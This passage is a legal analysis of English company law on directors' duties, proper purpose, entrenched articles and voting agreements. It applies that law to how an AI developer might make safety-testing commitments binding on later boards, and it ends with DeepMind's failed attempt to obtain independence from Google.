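To approve the hospitals' contract, the developer's board would have to check that the articles allow it and use its powers for a proper purpose (section 171). The directors would have to believe honestly that five years of testing in exchange for £50 million would promote the company's success (section 172). They would have to take reasonable care over the decision (section 174), perhaps by estimating how long each test would delay a release. A director who owned part of the laboratory would have to tell the others (section 177). A director who breached any of these duties could not use section 173 as a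 defence.

The duty in section 172 continues after the company has signed. Suppose in the third year the directors come to believe the tests are damaging the business. Section 173 protects them if they carry on testing, but section 172 contains no matching exception, so a shareholder might argue that they now have a duty to break the contract. The directors would usually have a good answer, since a company benefits from a reputation for keeping its contracts and from avoiding damages. They could also rely on *Fulham*, where a similar argument about directors' duties failed.

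## Can a board tie the hands of the directors who replace it?

A contract can satisfy section 173 and still fail because of the board's reasons for signing it. Under the proper purpose rule in section 171(b), directors may "only exercise powers for the purposes for which they are conferred". Delaware has a separate rule about boards that bind their successors, but English judges usually ask what the outgoing directors were trying to achieve.

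Most contracts that bind later directors raise no difficulty. When a board takes a ten-year lease, every board for the next ten years has to pay the rent, and the members can still elect whomever they like. The developer's contract with the hospitals would work the same way. Judges object when a board signs a contract in order to defeat the members' choice of its successors.

### Using a power for the wrong reason

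In the UK Supreme Court's *Eclairs Group Ltd v JKX Oil & Gas plc* (2015), Lord Sumption traced the rule to eighteenth-century cases about trustees. The rule applies to directors who stay within the wording of a power but use it for an improper reason. For example, articles often let directors issue new shares to anyone they choose, but directors who issue them to swing a vote abuse that power. Articles rarely state what a power is for, so judges work it out from the wording, its effect and the business context.

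Many of the old cases concern boards that interfered with members' meetings. In 1864 a court stopped the directors of a railway company from issuing shares to defeat a resolution to remove them. In 1875 another court held that directors could not schedule a meeting for a time when they knew hostile shareholders could not attend. In both cases the directors were trying to control a decision that belonged to the members.

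The leading test comes from the Privy Council's decision in *Smith (Howard) Ltd v Ampol Petroleum Ltd* (1974). The case was an appeal from New South Wales, but the judges treated English law as the same. Two shareholders, Ampol and Bulkships, together owned about 55% of a company called Millers. Ampol offered to buy the remaining shares at $2.27 each. A rival bidder, Howard Smith, then announced that it would offer $2.50, and the next day Millers' directors unanimously decided to recommend rejecting Ampol's offer as too low. But Howard Smith's bid could not succeed because Ampol and Bulkships refused to sell. In July 1972 the directors issued 4.5 million new shares to Howard Smith, which cut the two shareholders' combined holding to 36.6%.

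The directors said they had issued the shares to raise money. Millers did need money, but it normally borrowed it, and the trial judge found that the need was not yet critical. He concluded that the directors' main purpose was to turn the majority shareholders into a minority so that Howard Smith's bid could proceed. He accepted that they were not seeking personal gain or trying to keep their seats. The Privy Council agreed and held the share issue invalid.

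Under this test, the court leaves management to decide whether raising money was a good idea. But when the parties dispute which of several purposes was the "substantial or primary" one, the court can consider how urgent the claimed need was. If the need was real but not urgent, the judge may doubt directors who say they acted only to meet it. A judge reviewing a safety contract might well ask, therefore, why the board had to sign it when it did, but would not ask whether the tests were worthwhile.

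### Honest directors with mixed motives

Directors who sincerely want to protect their company can still break the rule. In 2013, the board of JKX, a listed oil and gas company, believed that two shareholders who together held 39% of its shares were trying to take control of it cheaply. One of them, Eclairs, had called for the chief executive and another director to be removed. JKX's articles allowed the board to suspend a shareholder's votes if it had good reason to think the shareholder had given false answers to questions about who had an interest in the shares. Six days before the annual meeting, the board decided that both shareholders' answers were inadequate and suspended their votes.

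The trial judge accepted that the directors wanted to benefit the company. But he set the suspensions aside because most of the directors who voted had wanted to get the board's resolutions through the meeting, whereas the power existed to make shareholders supply information. The Court of Appeal reversed him by a majority, partly because the shareholders could have kept their votes by telling the truth. The UK Supreme Court unanimously restored his decision. Lord Sumption said that a battle for control was probably where the rule had "the most valuable part to play", because that is when directors are most tempted to favour their allies.

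The judges disagreed about what to do when directors have both proper and improper purposes. Lord Sumption, with Lord Hodge's support, thought that directors breach section 171(b) if any improper purpose influences them, but that a court should set their decision aside only if they would not have made it without that purpose. He objected to ranking purposes by importance because directors whose reasons all support the same decision have no need to rank them. The other three judges declined to adopt his test without hearing full argument on it. Lord Mance doubted that it would be easier to apply than a test based on the directors' main purpose, since their discussions will often reveal that purpose, whereas they may never have considered what they would have done without the improper one.

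The choice of test could decide whether a safety contract survives. Suppose a board signs a testing contract while an investor is trying to replace it. If the directors mainly want the tests, but would not have signed if the investor had not appeared, the contract passes a main-purpose test but fails Lord Sumption's. If they mainly want to thwart the investor, but would have signed the same contract anyway, the results are reversed. The majority did not decide which test applies, so a careful board would want to pass both.

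It would also need to argue the point at trial. The judge in *Eclairs* thought it "virtually inevitable" that JKX's board would have suspended the votes even if it had considered only the missing information. But the judge refused to let JKX rely on this, because JKX had defended the suspensions as a legitimate way to defeat the two shareholders and had not argued the alternative.

### A contract signed on the way out

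*Howard Smith* and *Eclairs* were about shares and votes, but the same principle applies to contracts. According to *Lee Panavision Ltd v Lee Lighting Ltd (1991)*, a case summary by the barristers' set Maitland Chambers, Panavision managed Lee Lighting under an agreement that let it put its own nominees on Lee Lighting's board. Panavision knew that Lee Lighting's shareholders intended to end the agreement. The shareholders also planned to remove the nominees, but the nominees first committed Lee Lighting to a second management agreement with Panavision.

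Panavision asked for an injunction to stop Lee Lighting from ending that agreement, and the Court of Appeal refused. The judges reasoned that directors were there to manage the company, but shareholders had the right to choose the directors. It was therefore "unconstitutional" for directors who knew they were about to lose their seats to commit the company in this way, even if they said they had acted in good faith for its benefit.

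The content of the agreement mattered as well as its timing. If the nominees had ordered replacement light bulbs in their last week, the next board would have had to pay for them but could still have run the company. The second management agreement would have left Panavision running Lee Lighting whoever sat on the board, so the shareholders' vote would have changed very little.

### A contract that punishes a change of leadership

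A board can also make replacing it very expensive, which discourages members from doing so. *Criterion Properties Plc v Stratford UK Properties LLC and Others* (2004), decided by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, concerned a property partnership between Criterion, a British company, and Oaktree, a Delaware company. Oaktree provided most of the money and Criterion managed the buildings. In March 2000 Criterion's managing director, Aubrey Glaser, and another director signed an amendment that gave Oaktree the right to make Criterion buy it out at a price high enough to cripple Criterion. Oaktree could use that right if anyone took control of Criterion, or if Glaser or the chairman left.

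Oaktree had a business reason to care who ran its partner. A summary of the High Court's 2002 decision in *Criterion Properties Plc v Stratford UK Properties Llc and others* records a concern that another party was taking Criterion over and would endanger working relationships. Criterion dismissed Glaser in April 2001 and asked the court to declare, without a full trial, that the amendment did not bind it. Oaktree counterclaimed for an order forcing Criterion to perform the amendment.

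Mr Justice Hart ruled for Criterion, holding that the agreement was unenforceable. He left open the possibility that a board could sometimes defend its company against a hostile buyer, drawing on an earlier judge's suggestion that directors might act to save a company from "impotence and beggary". In December 2002 the Court of Appeal agreed that the directors had misused their powers, but thought a trial was necessary to decide whether Oaktree could fairly enforce the agreement.

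The House of Lords also refused to decide without a trial whether Oaktree could enforce the amendment. It sent the case back, but said that the lower courts had asked the wrong question. Everyone accepted for the purposes of the application that Oaktree's directors had been honest, so whether the amendment bound Criterion depended on whether the people who signed it had authority to do so. The parties had not properly argued that point. Lord Scott observed that the buyout right would obstruct any takeover, including one that Criterion's shareholders might welcome.

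### Why the Craven Cottage promise was different

The football company's directors in *Fulham* also made a long-term promise, but they made it to earn money for the company, not to keep their seats or frustrate a vote. They and Ruxley held all the shares, so there were no other shareholders whose choice of board the promise could defeat.

The cases are therefore consistent. A board may make a lasting promise that constrains later directors when the other side's reliance on it benefits the company, but not when the main aim is to ensure that the members gain nothing by electing different directors. This creates a difficulty for anyone designing a lock, because its purpose is to make a safety policy hard for later boards to weaken. Minutes that record only a wish to stop future directors from dropping the policy would help anyone challenging the lock. It would be better for the board to explain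 why it believes a reliable promise is useful to the company now.

Judges do not treat every deal that weakens shareholders' protections as improper. In *CAS (Nominees) Ltd & Ors v Nottingham Forest FC PLC*, as summarised by Maitland Chambers, shareholders objected to a deal to bring new capital into a football club, partly because of its effect on protections such as the need for a special resolution. The court was satisfied that the company's only purpose was a genuine desire to raise capital, and found it difficult to see how that could be improper.

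### The same lock in a calm year and in the last week

Suppose a charity agrees to give a British AI developer £5 million for safety research. In return, the developer promises that for three years a named laboratory will test every new model before release. The board signs after two months of negotiation, at a time when no investor is trying to replace the directors. Two years later, a new majority owner appoints directors who think the tests are a waste of money.

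The new board would struggle to show an improper purpose. In *Saxon Woods Investments Limited and others v Costa* (2026), a company had joined a shareholders' agreement that committed it to work towards a sale by the end of 2019. The UK Supreme Court inferred from this that the board had believed at the time that this plan was the most likely to promote the company's success. A judge could infer the same about the testing contract, especially if the minutes discussed the charity's money and the cost of delayed releases.

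Now suppose the board signs the same contract on a Thursday, and on the following Monday an investor with 60% of the votes will propose a resolution to replace all the directors. The investor has said publicly that it will end outside testing. The board has time to act because section 312 of the Act requires at least 28 days' notice of a resolution to remove a director. The directors sincerely believe that untested models are dangerous and that the investor is reckless.

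Their sincerity would probably not save the contract. JKX's directors were sincere too, and Lord Sumption said shareholders are entitled to challenge management "for good reasons or bad". A judge would want to know why a company that had managed without this contract for years needed it four days before the vote. The directors would have a better answer if a model was due for release that week and the laboratory would not start work without a contract. A nearly final draft from before the investor appeared would also help, because it would suggest they would have signed anyway.

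The directors might instead argue that they were saving the company from ruin, which Mr Justice Hart thought a board could sometimes do. An investor who planned to remove every safeguard might expose the company to enormous legal claims. But the argument fits badly with *Eclairs*, where the directors also thought they were protecting the company. Most disputes about safety policy will be less clear than a plan to remove every safeguard. The investor may just think that a cheaper test is good enough, and the members decide whether directors with that view should run the company.

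Some terms would look suspicious even in March. A term requiring the company to pay the charity £200 million whenever the chief executive left would resemble the amendment in *Criterion*, because the payment would have little to do with testing. A term that let the charity stop its funding if the tests stopped would be much easier to defend. It would apply the same way whoever ran the company, and the charity would lose only the tests it had agreed to fund.

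A board can also reduce the risk by asking the members to approve the contract before signing it. Members can sometimes ratify what directors have done for an improper purpose, and ICLR's *Hogg v Cramphorn Ltd*, the law reporters' entry on a 1960s share-issue case, lists ratification by a general meeting among the issues. The members may well agree when no challenge to the board is pending, but in the last week before a hostile vote, the board would be seeking approval from the people whose decision it was trying to prevent.

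### What happens to the contract

A board's improper purpose does not always release the company from its contract. *Rolled Steel and Akindele* (Ho, 2002), a post to a lawyers' discussion group, summarises one earlier case as holding that a contract binds the company even if a director breached a duty by making it, unless the other party had notice of the breach. The laboratory might have signed its standard terms without knowing about Monday's vote. A charity that had urged the directors to sign before the investor could stop them would be in a much weaker position, as Panavision was.

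In *Criterion*, Lord Nicholls said that the answer depends on ordinary rules about authority. Directors have actual authority to do what the company has empowered them to do. They may also have apparent authority if the company has led an outsider to believe that they can make the deal, but not if the outsider knows that they can't. A rule from *Royal British Bank v Turquand* (1856) lets outsiders assume that a company has followed its internal procedures. In *From Jonathon Moore*, a post from the day after the Lords' decision, Stevens (2004) thought it unclear whether that rule could make a contract like Oaktree's binding.

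Section 40 of the Companies Act 2006 further protects outsiders who deal with a company in good faith, by treating the directors' power to bind the company as free of any limitation under its constitution. The law presumes good faith unless someone proves otherwise, and outsiders do not have to check what the articles allow. Knowing that the directors are exceeding their powers under the constitution does not, on its own, put an outsider in bad faith. So if the articles barred the board from signing contracts worth more than £1 million, the charity could normally still enforce its £5 million agreement.

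It is less clear whether section 40 helps when directors acted for an improper purpose. In *Eclairs*, Lord Sumption described the proper purpose rule as a principle that judges impose on directors and that does not depend on the terms of the articles. On that view, the rule is not a limitation "under the company's constitution", so section 40 does not remove it. But in *Criterion*, where the complaint was also about the directors' purpose, Lord Nicholls told the courts to take account of the predecessors of section 40.

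An innocent laboratory could probably rely on apparent authority in either case, so the uncertainty matters mainly for a charity that knew what the board was doing. If section 40 applies, the charity can argue that knowledge alone is not bad faith. But a court might well find bad faith if the charity had helped plan the contract as a way of defeating the vote.

Section 40 also has limits. Under section 41, the company can usually cancel a contract that depends on section 40 if the other party is one of its directors or someone connected with one, such as a company that a founder owns. Under section 40(4), a member can still ask a court to stop directors from doing something beyond their powers, but not once the company is legally obliged to do it. An investor who hears about a last-minute contract therefore has good reason to go to court before the board signs. Courts can move quickly. The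 shareholders in *Eclairs* sued the day before the meeting, and JKX agreed the same day to let them vote while the court decided whether those votes would count.

If a court sets the contract aside, the other party may have to return what it has received. Lord Nicholls said that the company can recover its assets if the other party still has them, and can also claim their value. It does not have to prove fault, although a recipient who has changed position since receiving the assets may have a defence. Suppose the company had paid the charity £2 million to monitor the tests. The charity could have to repay it even if it had acted honestly, unless, for instance, it had already spent the money on monitoring. If the company had promised the £2 million but not yet paid it, there would be nothing to return. In the extracts from *Criterion Properties plc v Stratford UK Properties LLC and others*,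 Lord Scott treats enforceability as the only question when nobody has yet performed the contract.

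## How firmly can a safety rule be written into the articles?

A rule in the articles lasts until the members change it, whereas a contract with a laboratory or a charity usually ends on a fixed date. Suppose a British developer adopts an article that bars it from releasing a new model until an outside laboratory has tested whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. A board that wants to skip the test must ask the members to change the article, which takes a special resolution, or something stricter if the company has entrenched the article.

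### What section 22 permits

Judges used to refuse to let a company make its articles harder to change. Jaffey, in *Restraining the Exercise of Corporate Statutory Powers*, describes an 1879 case about a London tramway company whose articles included a provision meant to be unalterable. The judge held that no company could contract out of its statutory power to change its articles. A later judge disregarded an article that required a four-fifths majority, so the members could still amend with three-quarters. By 1985 a company could entrench a provision by putting it in its memorandum of association, then a second constitutional document alongside the articles.

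The *Companies Act 2006* moved entrenchment into the articles. Section 22(1) lets a company's articles set stricter conditions or procedures for amending or repealing "specified provisions" than those for a special resolution. A developer could require 90% of the votes to change its safety article, or two votes held six months apart. It could also require the consent of an outsider or of one class of shareholders. *Entrenchment Provisions in Articles of Association*, a guide by the law firm Myerson, gives both kinds of consent as examples.

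If article 12 contains the testing rule and article 13 requires 90% of the votes to change article 12, then article 13 should also require 90% of the votes to change itself. Otherwise members with 75% could try to delete article 13 and then article 12 at the same meeting. The testing rule also needs to set out its requirements in the article itself, because an article that merely told the board to maintain a safety framework would leave the board free to rewrite the framework.

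Section 23 requires a company to notify the registrar of companies, who keeps the public records at Companies House, when it is formed with an entrenched provision, adds one later or removes one. The company must also notify the registrar when a court order restricts its power to amend its articles, or lifts such a restriction. According to Myerson, a new company ticks a box on its registration form, and an existing one files form CC01 to report a new entrenched provision or CC02 to report a removal.

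When a company with an entrenched provision amends any of its articles and has to file the amendment, section 24 requires it to also send a statement certifying that it made the change in accordance with its articles and any relevant court order.

These filings let an investor or a journalist find out that a lock exists, but they do little to enforce it. The registrar may accept the company's statement as sufficient evidence, without checking that 90% of the votes were in favour. Under section 26, a company also has 15 days after an amendment takes effect to file its new articles, so it could release a model before the public learns that the safety article meant to cover it is gone.

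### The part of section 22 that is not in force

Section 22(2) would allow a company to entrench a provision only in the articles with which it is formed, or by a later amendment to which every member agrees. The rest of the section came into force on 1 October 2009, but the government held this subsection back shortly before that date.

The Department for Business, Innovation and Skills' *Explanatory Memorandum to the Companies Act 2006 and Limited Liability Partnerships* (2009) explains that the problem was class rights, which belong to one class of shares but not others. Suppose a developer wants to raise money by issuing preferred shares, whose owners get their money back first if the company is wound up. The investors will want the articles to say that nobody can remove this priority without the consent of 75% of the preferred shares. This consent is required in addition to a special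 resolution, so the provision might count as entrenchment. If it did, section 22(2) would let anyone with a single ordinary share stop the company from adding it.

The Department for Business, Innovation and Skills had not intended to make it so difficult to create or modify classes of shares. Both respondents to its paper on the subject agreed that the subsection should be delayed, and the department promised to consult further.

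The subsection still seems not to be in force. The official text of the *Companies Act 2006*, up to date to 3 August 2025, marks section 22 as only "partly in force", and there is no sign that this has changed since. A developer should check before relying on this, because ministers could bring the subsection into force with a short order.

As Myerson points out, members can entrench a provision by special resolution while the subsection is not in force. A developer that did not consider entrenchment when it was formed can therefore still adopt it. However, entrenchment can be easier to add than to remove. Founders with 80% of the votes could add a 90% threshold against the wishes of all the other members, but would then need some of those members' votes to remove it.

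A minority that objected to the new lock could challenge it in court. The traditional test is whether the members changed the articles in good faith for the benefit of the company as a whole, although Jaffey notes that lawyers disagree about what this means. A member could also complain of unfair prejudice, which lets judges intervene when a company's affairs are run unfairly at some members' expense. An investor might argue, for example, that a near-permanent restriction on releasing models had made its shares less valuable. The safest time to adopt a lock is therefore when the company is formed, or soon afterwards while it has few members and all of them agree. Such a lock would also comply with section 22(2) if ministers ever brought that provision into force.

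### What all the members can undo together

Under section 22(3), the members can still amend an entrenched article if they all agree, and so can a court or other authority that has the power to alter the articles. Section 22(4) leaves all such powers intact. For example, a judge who upholds a complaint of unfair prejudice can alter the articles as part of the remedy.

Requiring unanimity is a strong protection in a company with 200 unrelated shareholders, because someone will nearly always disagree or fail to reply. It gives no protection when there is only one shareholder. A parent company that owns every share is "all the members", and can quickly delete the safety article, the 90% threshold and a charity's right to be consulted. Better drafting could not prevent this, because the power comes from the Act. Myerson concludes that permanent entrenchment is impossible.

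This makes it important for an outside body meant to guard the policy to be a member. If the articles require a charity's consent to any change but the charity owns no shares, the shareholders can unanimously remove the requirement without asking the charity. Once the charity holds even one share, they need its agreement, because "all the members" now includes the charity.

Legislation can take away a sole owner's power to change entrenched articles. Section 22(3)(a) of the Companies Act 2006 lets a company's members amend such articles if they all agree, but a 2020 order disapplied that rule for the Scottish National Investment Bank, which the Scottish Government owns. An ordinary AI developer cannot exempt itself from the rule.

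### Promises about how to vote

Members who want a safety article to last could also promise one another not to vote to weaken it. The leading case on such promises is *Russell v Northern Bank Development Corporation* (House of Lords, 1992). It concerned Tyrone Brick, which ran a brickworks in Northern Ireland. Four executives held 20 shares each and the bank held 120. All five shareholders and the company signed an agreement that the company would not create or issue more share capital without every party's written consent.

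In March 1988 the board called a meeting to consider a resolution that would allow the company to issue 3,999,000 new shares. One of the executives, Samuel Russell, asked for an injunction to stop the others from voting on it. The trial judge and a majority of the Court of Appeal ruled against him because they thought the agreement unlawfully restricted the company's statutory power to increase its capital. In the House of Lords, Russell sought only a declaration of his rights.

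He won. Lord Jauncey, with whom the other judges agreed, separated the company's promise from the shareholders' promises. The company had promised not to use a power that legislation gave it, possibly for as long as any of the parties remained a shareholder. Lord Jauncey considered this "as obnoxious as if it had been in the articles of association" and therefore unenforceable. But shareholders may generally vote as they please and can agree with others how to vote, so their promises to each other were valid without the company's.

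An agreement of this sort binds only the people who make it. In *Grays Timber Products Limited v Her Majesty's Revenue and Customs* (2010), the UK Supreme Court considered a manager's agreement with his company and with shareholders who owned about 84% of its ordinary shares. Under one clause, the agreement was to prevail over the articles. Lord Walker noted that, under *Russell*, a shareholders' agreement cannot restrict a company's statutory power to amend its articles. He also quoted an older judgment that contracts between shareholders do not bind people who buy those shareholders' shares, or new shareholders who have not agreed to the contracts. He did not decide the case on this ground because nobody had argued it, and he remarked that lawyers had discussed at length how far *Russell* went.

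Much of that discussion is about whether Lord Jauncey's distinction has any substance. Ferran (1994), in *The Decision of the House of Lords in Russell v. Northern Bank*, called it technical and said that it depended on ignoring the practical consequences of a voting agreement. Tyrone Brick's five shareholders held all of its issued shares, so if all of them were bound not to vote for new capital, the company could not create any, just as if its own promise had been valid. Other critics went further, and one accused the House of Lords of having "usurped the function of the legislature".

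Jaffey agrees that the two halves of the decision fit together badly, but would resolve the conflict by giving companies more freedom. Before 1856, the partners in a joint stock company could agree any rules for changing its terms. Parliament then introduced the power to amend articles by special resolution. Jaffey thinks it probably did so to ensure that the new registered companies could change their articles, and had no reason to stop shareholders from choosing a stricter procedure. If so, there is no obvious reason why a company should not accept a restriction too, as long as someone with proper authority agrees to it. Another commentator, Davenport, observed that lenders regularly rely on such promises. He also argued that the ruling on the company's promise did not strictly bind later courts, because both sides in *Russell* had agreed on that point of law.

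There is some justification for the distinction. A promise by the company affects everyone who later buys a share, including people who have never seen the contract, whereas a voting agreement binds only the shareholders who sign it. This hardly matters in a brickworks with five shareholders, but it does matter for an AI developer that sells new shares every year, because the agreement does not control the new votes unless the buyers also sign it.

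Section 22 has also removed part of Lord Jauncey's reasoning. He rejected the company's promise by comparing it to a restriction in the articles, and companies may now put many such restrictions in their articles. This might help a charity argue that a developer's promise never to amend its safety article is now valid, but the promise would probably still be unenforceable. The Act permits the restriction only in the articles, where the public can read it and the members can remove it unanimously, and a private contract with an outsider has neither feature.

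Shareholders should also be careful about whom they promise their votes to. Jaffey suggests that a member who is not party to a voting agreement might have grounds to complain if another shareholder has given up an independent vote in return for an outside benefit. An agreement among founders to protect the safety article would be fairly secure, but the same promise would be easier to challenge if a founder made it in return for a charity's money.

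### When a new article breaks an old contract

A change to the articles may prevent a company from performing a contract it has made about something else. In December 1933 Southern Foundries appointed Mr Shirlaw as managing director for ten years. Another company, Federated, later took over Southern Foundries, and the articles were changed to let Federated remove any director. Federated then removed Shirlaw as a director, which also ended his job as managing director.

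Shirlaw sued for breach of contract and won £12,000. The Court of Appeal upheld the award in 1939. A majority found that the company had implicitly promised not to remove him as a director during the ten years, and all three judges found that it had also implicitly promised not to change its articles to create a right to remove him. In the House of Lords the following year, there was some doubt about the second promise. But according to Jaffey, the Lords were clear that such a promise would be valid, and that a company that broke it might have to pay damages but could not be stopped from changing its articles. LawTeacher's *Shirlaw v Southern Foundries*, a case summary updated in March 2026, still treats the principle as good law.

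This is hard to reconcile with Lord Jauncey's view that a company's promise not to use a statutory power is unenforceable, since breaking a promise with no legal force should not lead to damages. Jaffey reads the earlier cases as treating such promises as valid but enforceable only through damages. But those cases differ on the remedy. In 1915 a judge granted an injunction to stop a rubber company from calling a meeting to delete an article that let the claimant appoint two directors, a right the company had also agreed to by contract. In the 1980s Mr Justice Scott preferred damages.

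A developer can avoid most of this uncertainty by promising the tests themselves. If it has promised a group of hospitals five years of testing, and the members then delete the safety article so that the board can stop testing, the hospitals can sue over the missing tests without having to show that the company had any duty to leave its articles alone. But neither the hospitals nor a charity should expect a judge to prevent the members from voting.

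### Extra votes and class rights

A company can also protect a rule by giving some shares extra votes on particular resolutions. In *Bushell v Faith* (1970), the articles gave a director three votes per share, instead of one, on any resolution to remove him. He owned a third of the shares, so he had three votes for every two that the other shareholders could cast. The Companies Act then in force allowed members to remove a director by ordinary resolution regardless of the articles, as section 168 does now, but it did not fix the number of votes per share. The House of Lords upheld the article. In an extract in legalguide.ie's *Termination of Office*, Lord Upjohn notes that nothing in the Act prohibited special voting rights for a director under attack. Lord Morris dissented, and Ma, in *Removal of Directors*, considers whether the article defeated Parliament's purpose. A developer could use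 the same device to give a charity's single share 40% of the votes on any resolution to amend the safety article or remove the charity's nominee from the board. The charity could then block an amendment, which needs 75% of the votes, but it would need at least half the votes to block a removal. If the members added the extra votes later, a minority might challenge them as unfairly prejudicial, a risk that Moore and Gillyon examine in *"Loyalty Shares" and Weighted Voting Rights in Companies*.

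Class rights give a group of shareholders a veto over changes to those rights. Under section 630 of the Act, a company can vary the rights of a class of shares only by the method in its articles. If they give none, it needs the written consent of the holders of three-quarters of that class by nominal value, or a special resolution at a separate meeting of the class. Shareholders outside the class cannot outvote it, however many shares they own. A class can consist of a single member, as the UK Supreme Court confirmed in *Grays Timber*. In the *Cumbrian Newspapers* case of the 1980s, the articles gave one newspaper company a right of first refusal over new shares and the power to appoint a director, and Mr Justice Scott treated these as class rights. Courts will set aside a change made without the necessary consent. The Court of Appeal's *DnaNudge v Ventura Capital* (2023) records that a High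 Court judge had declared void a company's conversion of all its preferred shares into ordinary shares, because the holders of more than 75% of the preferred shares had not agreed in writing. A company limited by guarantee has no shares, but section 631 gives similar protection to classes of its members.

### A 90% threshold compared with a single share

Suppose a developer has 1,000 shares with one vote each. The founders own 300 and investors own the other 700. The articles contain the safety article and a provision that members may change either of them only with at least 90% of all the votes in the company.

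At first the threshold adds nothing against the investors. They have 70% of the votes, which is too little even for a special resolution, so the founders could block a change without any entrenchment. The company then sells new shares to outsiders to pay for computing power, and the founders cannot afford to buy any. Their 300 shares become a smaller part of the whole:

| Total shares | Founders' votes | Everyone else's votes | Can the others change an ordinary article? | Can they change the safety article? |
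|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30% | 70% | No | No |
| 1,200 | 25% | 75% | Yes | No |
| 3,000 | 10% | 90% | Yes | Yes |
| 3,750 | 8% | 92% | Yes | Yes |

The founders lose their ordinary veto once the company has issued 200 new shares, but the 90% threshold preserves their veto over the safety article until the company has issued 2,000. Once they hold only 8%, the other shareholders can delete the article if they all vote together. The company can reach this point without amending the lock, just by issuing shares to raise money, as investors expect a young AI developer to do.

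At 8% the founders still have a little power. There are now 3,750 votes, of which 90% is 3,375. The investors have 3,450, so they fail if the holders of just 76 shares side with the founders or forget to vote. The drafter should therefore require 90% of all the votes in the company. If the article required only 90% of the votes cast, unused votes would not count, and the investors could succeed on a low turnout. For example, if the holders of 80 investor shares did not vote, the remaining investors would have about 91.8% of the votes cast, but only 89.9% of all the votes.

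A higher threshold would delay the problem. At 95%, the founders would keep their veto until the company had issued 5,000 new shares. A rule that every shareholder must agree would remove the risk from dilution, but it would also give a veto to an employee with one share. The company might then be unable to correct a badly designed test because one shareholder wanted to be paid for their vote or could not be found.

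The founders could not easily argue that each new issue of shares infringed their class rights. Jaffey cites cases in which courts refused to imply a right for a class of shareholders to keep its proportion of the votes. The founders would have to bargain for an express right, such as a veto over new shares, which investors are unlikely to accept because it would let the founders block the company from raising money that way.

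Suppose instead that, when the company was formed, it issued one special share to an independent safety body. The articles bar any change to the safety article, or to the rights of the special share, without that body's written consent. The body's share of the votes falls from one in 1,001 to one in 3,751, but its consent is still required. Section 22(1) allows this requirement, and section 630 protects the right attached to the share. Because the body is a member, the other shareholders cannot use section 22(3) without its agreement, even if a single buyer acquires all the other shares.

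The single share is also more flexible than a high threshold. If the laboratory's tests go out of date, the safety body can agree to better ones within a week, without the company having to find thousands of votes. The safety body can also refuse a change that would only make the tests easier to pass. The founders' veto would offer less protection against such a change, even if it had survived, because the founders may want easier tests themselves.

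The disadvantage is that everything depends on the safety body. If the developer can choose the body's trustees, or pays most of its costs, the body may agree to whatever the board proposes. It may also run out of money and close, or sell its share to someone who cares less about safety. The articles should therefore allow it to transfer the share only to a similar body, and specify who will choose that successor if the original body can no longer act.

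## Would a different kind of company have protected DeepMind's safety aims?

DeepMind, an AI laboratory founded in London in 2010, made the main British attempt to put an independent body between an AI developer and its owner. Google bought it in 2014, and DeepMind's leaders spent years asking for a legal structure that would prevent Google from having sole control of their most powerful systems. Google ended the talks in 2021. Some of the structures DeepMind could have considered offer protection that an ordinary company cannot write into its articles, but most of them make it hard to raise money, and by then DeepMind could not adopt any of them without Google's agreement.

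### What DeepMind asked for

The founders were in their strongest position before the sale. *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026) is a history of DeepMind that draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with its chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Mallaby writes that Facebook offered more money than Google, but that Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could supply enough computing power.

DeepMind also obtained a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. DeepMind and Google signed it the year before the purchase, according to 9to5Google's summary of a report in the magazine *1843*. The agreement stopped Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property. It also gave an Ethics Board sole control of any artificial general intelligence (roughly, a system that can match people at most mental work) that DeepMind built. The report's source was a person familiar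 with the deal.

This contract had a counterparty and formed part of a large paid transaction, so an argument that it fettered the directors would probably have failed. But the sale made Google the owner of the other party to the contract. Two parties can always cancel a contract by agreement, and an owner can appoint directors who will agree. The founders could have resisted that only if they had signed the contract themselves, or if it gave the Ethics Board rights of its own.

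In 2015 a safety board met at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, where Musk and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, listened to DeepMind's plans. Both then backed OpenAI, a rival laboratory that started later that year. According to Mallaby, Hassabis felt double-crossed. A DeepMind director who did the same would have been accountable for it under section 175, the duty to avoid conflicts of interest, but outsiders on an advisory board do not owe that duty.

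After that, DeepMind's leaders wanted something more formal. Mallaby describes a proposal for a board with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet (Google's parent company since 2015) and three independents. DeepMind would become a "global interest company", a label that described its aims but is not a legal form in British law. Its legal form would be a company limited by guarantee. The plan called for $5 billion of funding, and Hoffman pledged $1 billion even though he had also backed OpenAI. A 2018 term sheet (a summary of a proposed deal, usually not binding) included $15 billion of funding.

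Google ended the talks in April 2021 without a deal, according to Audioboom's *Google AI Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Gain More Autonomy* (2021), a podcast with the Wall Street Journal reporter who broke the story. DeepMind's founders had argued that no single corporation should control such powerful technology. Google replied that independence made little sense after it had invested so much money. According to Singh's summary of the Journal's report, *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (2021), the options had included a partial spin-out and a legal structure of the kind non-profits use, but DeepMind got an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives. Two years later, Google merged DeepMind with its Brain research group, as Alba and Love reported in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (2023).

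### A company that nobody can buy

On a board of nine, Alphabet's three directors would have needed the votes of two independents to win. This would have done little to constrain Alphabet if it had kept all the shares, because it could have replaced the whole board. For the independents to be an effective check, Alphabet also had to give up power as a member, which helps to explain why DeepMind wanted a company limited by guarantee.

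A company limited by guarantee has no shares, and each member normally has one vote. Under the government's default articles, members cannot transfer their membership, and nobody can join without the directors' approval. A rival therefore cannot take control by buying out the members one at a time.

The guarantee form does not protect a company's purpose from its own members, who can change it by special resolution. Co-operatives UK's *Converting a company into a society* explains that in a guarantee company this takes three-quarters of the voting members, rather than of the voting shares. No outsider has to consent unless the articles say so.

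How well the company's purpose was protected would have depended a good deal on its membership rules. Suppose the nine directors in DeepMind's proposal had also been its only members. If everyone voted, changing the articles would have taken seven votes, so any three members could have blocked a change. But removing a director would have taken only five votes, and under some companies' articles, anyone who leaves the board also stops being a member. With that rule, Alphabet's three directors and two of the independents could have voted DeepMind's three off the board, leaving six members. Their five votes would then have been 83% of the total, enough to rewrite the company's purpose. To prevent this, the articles would have had to let directors remain members after losing their board seats.

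They would also have had to say who could admit new members. Under the default rule, a majority of the board could admit enough allies to swing a vote. A court might set those admissions aside under the proper purpose rule, but only if somebody sued.

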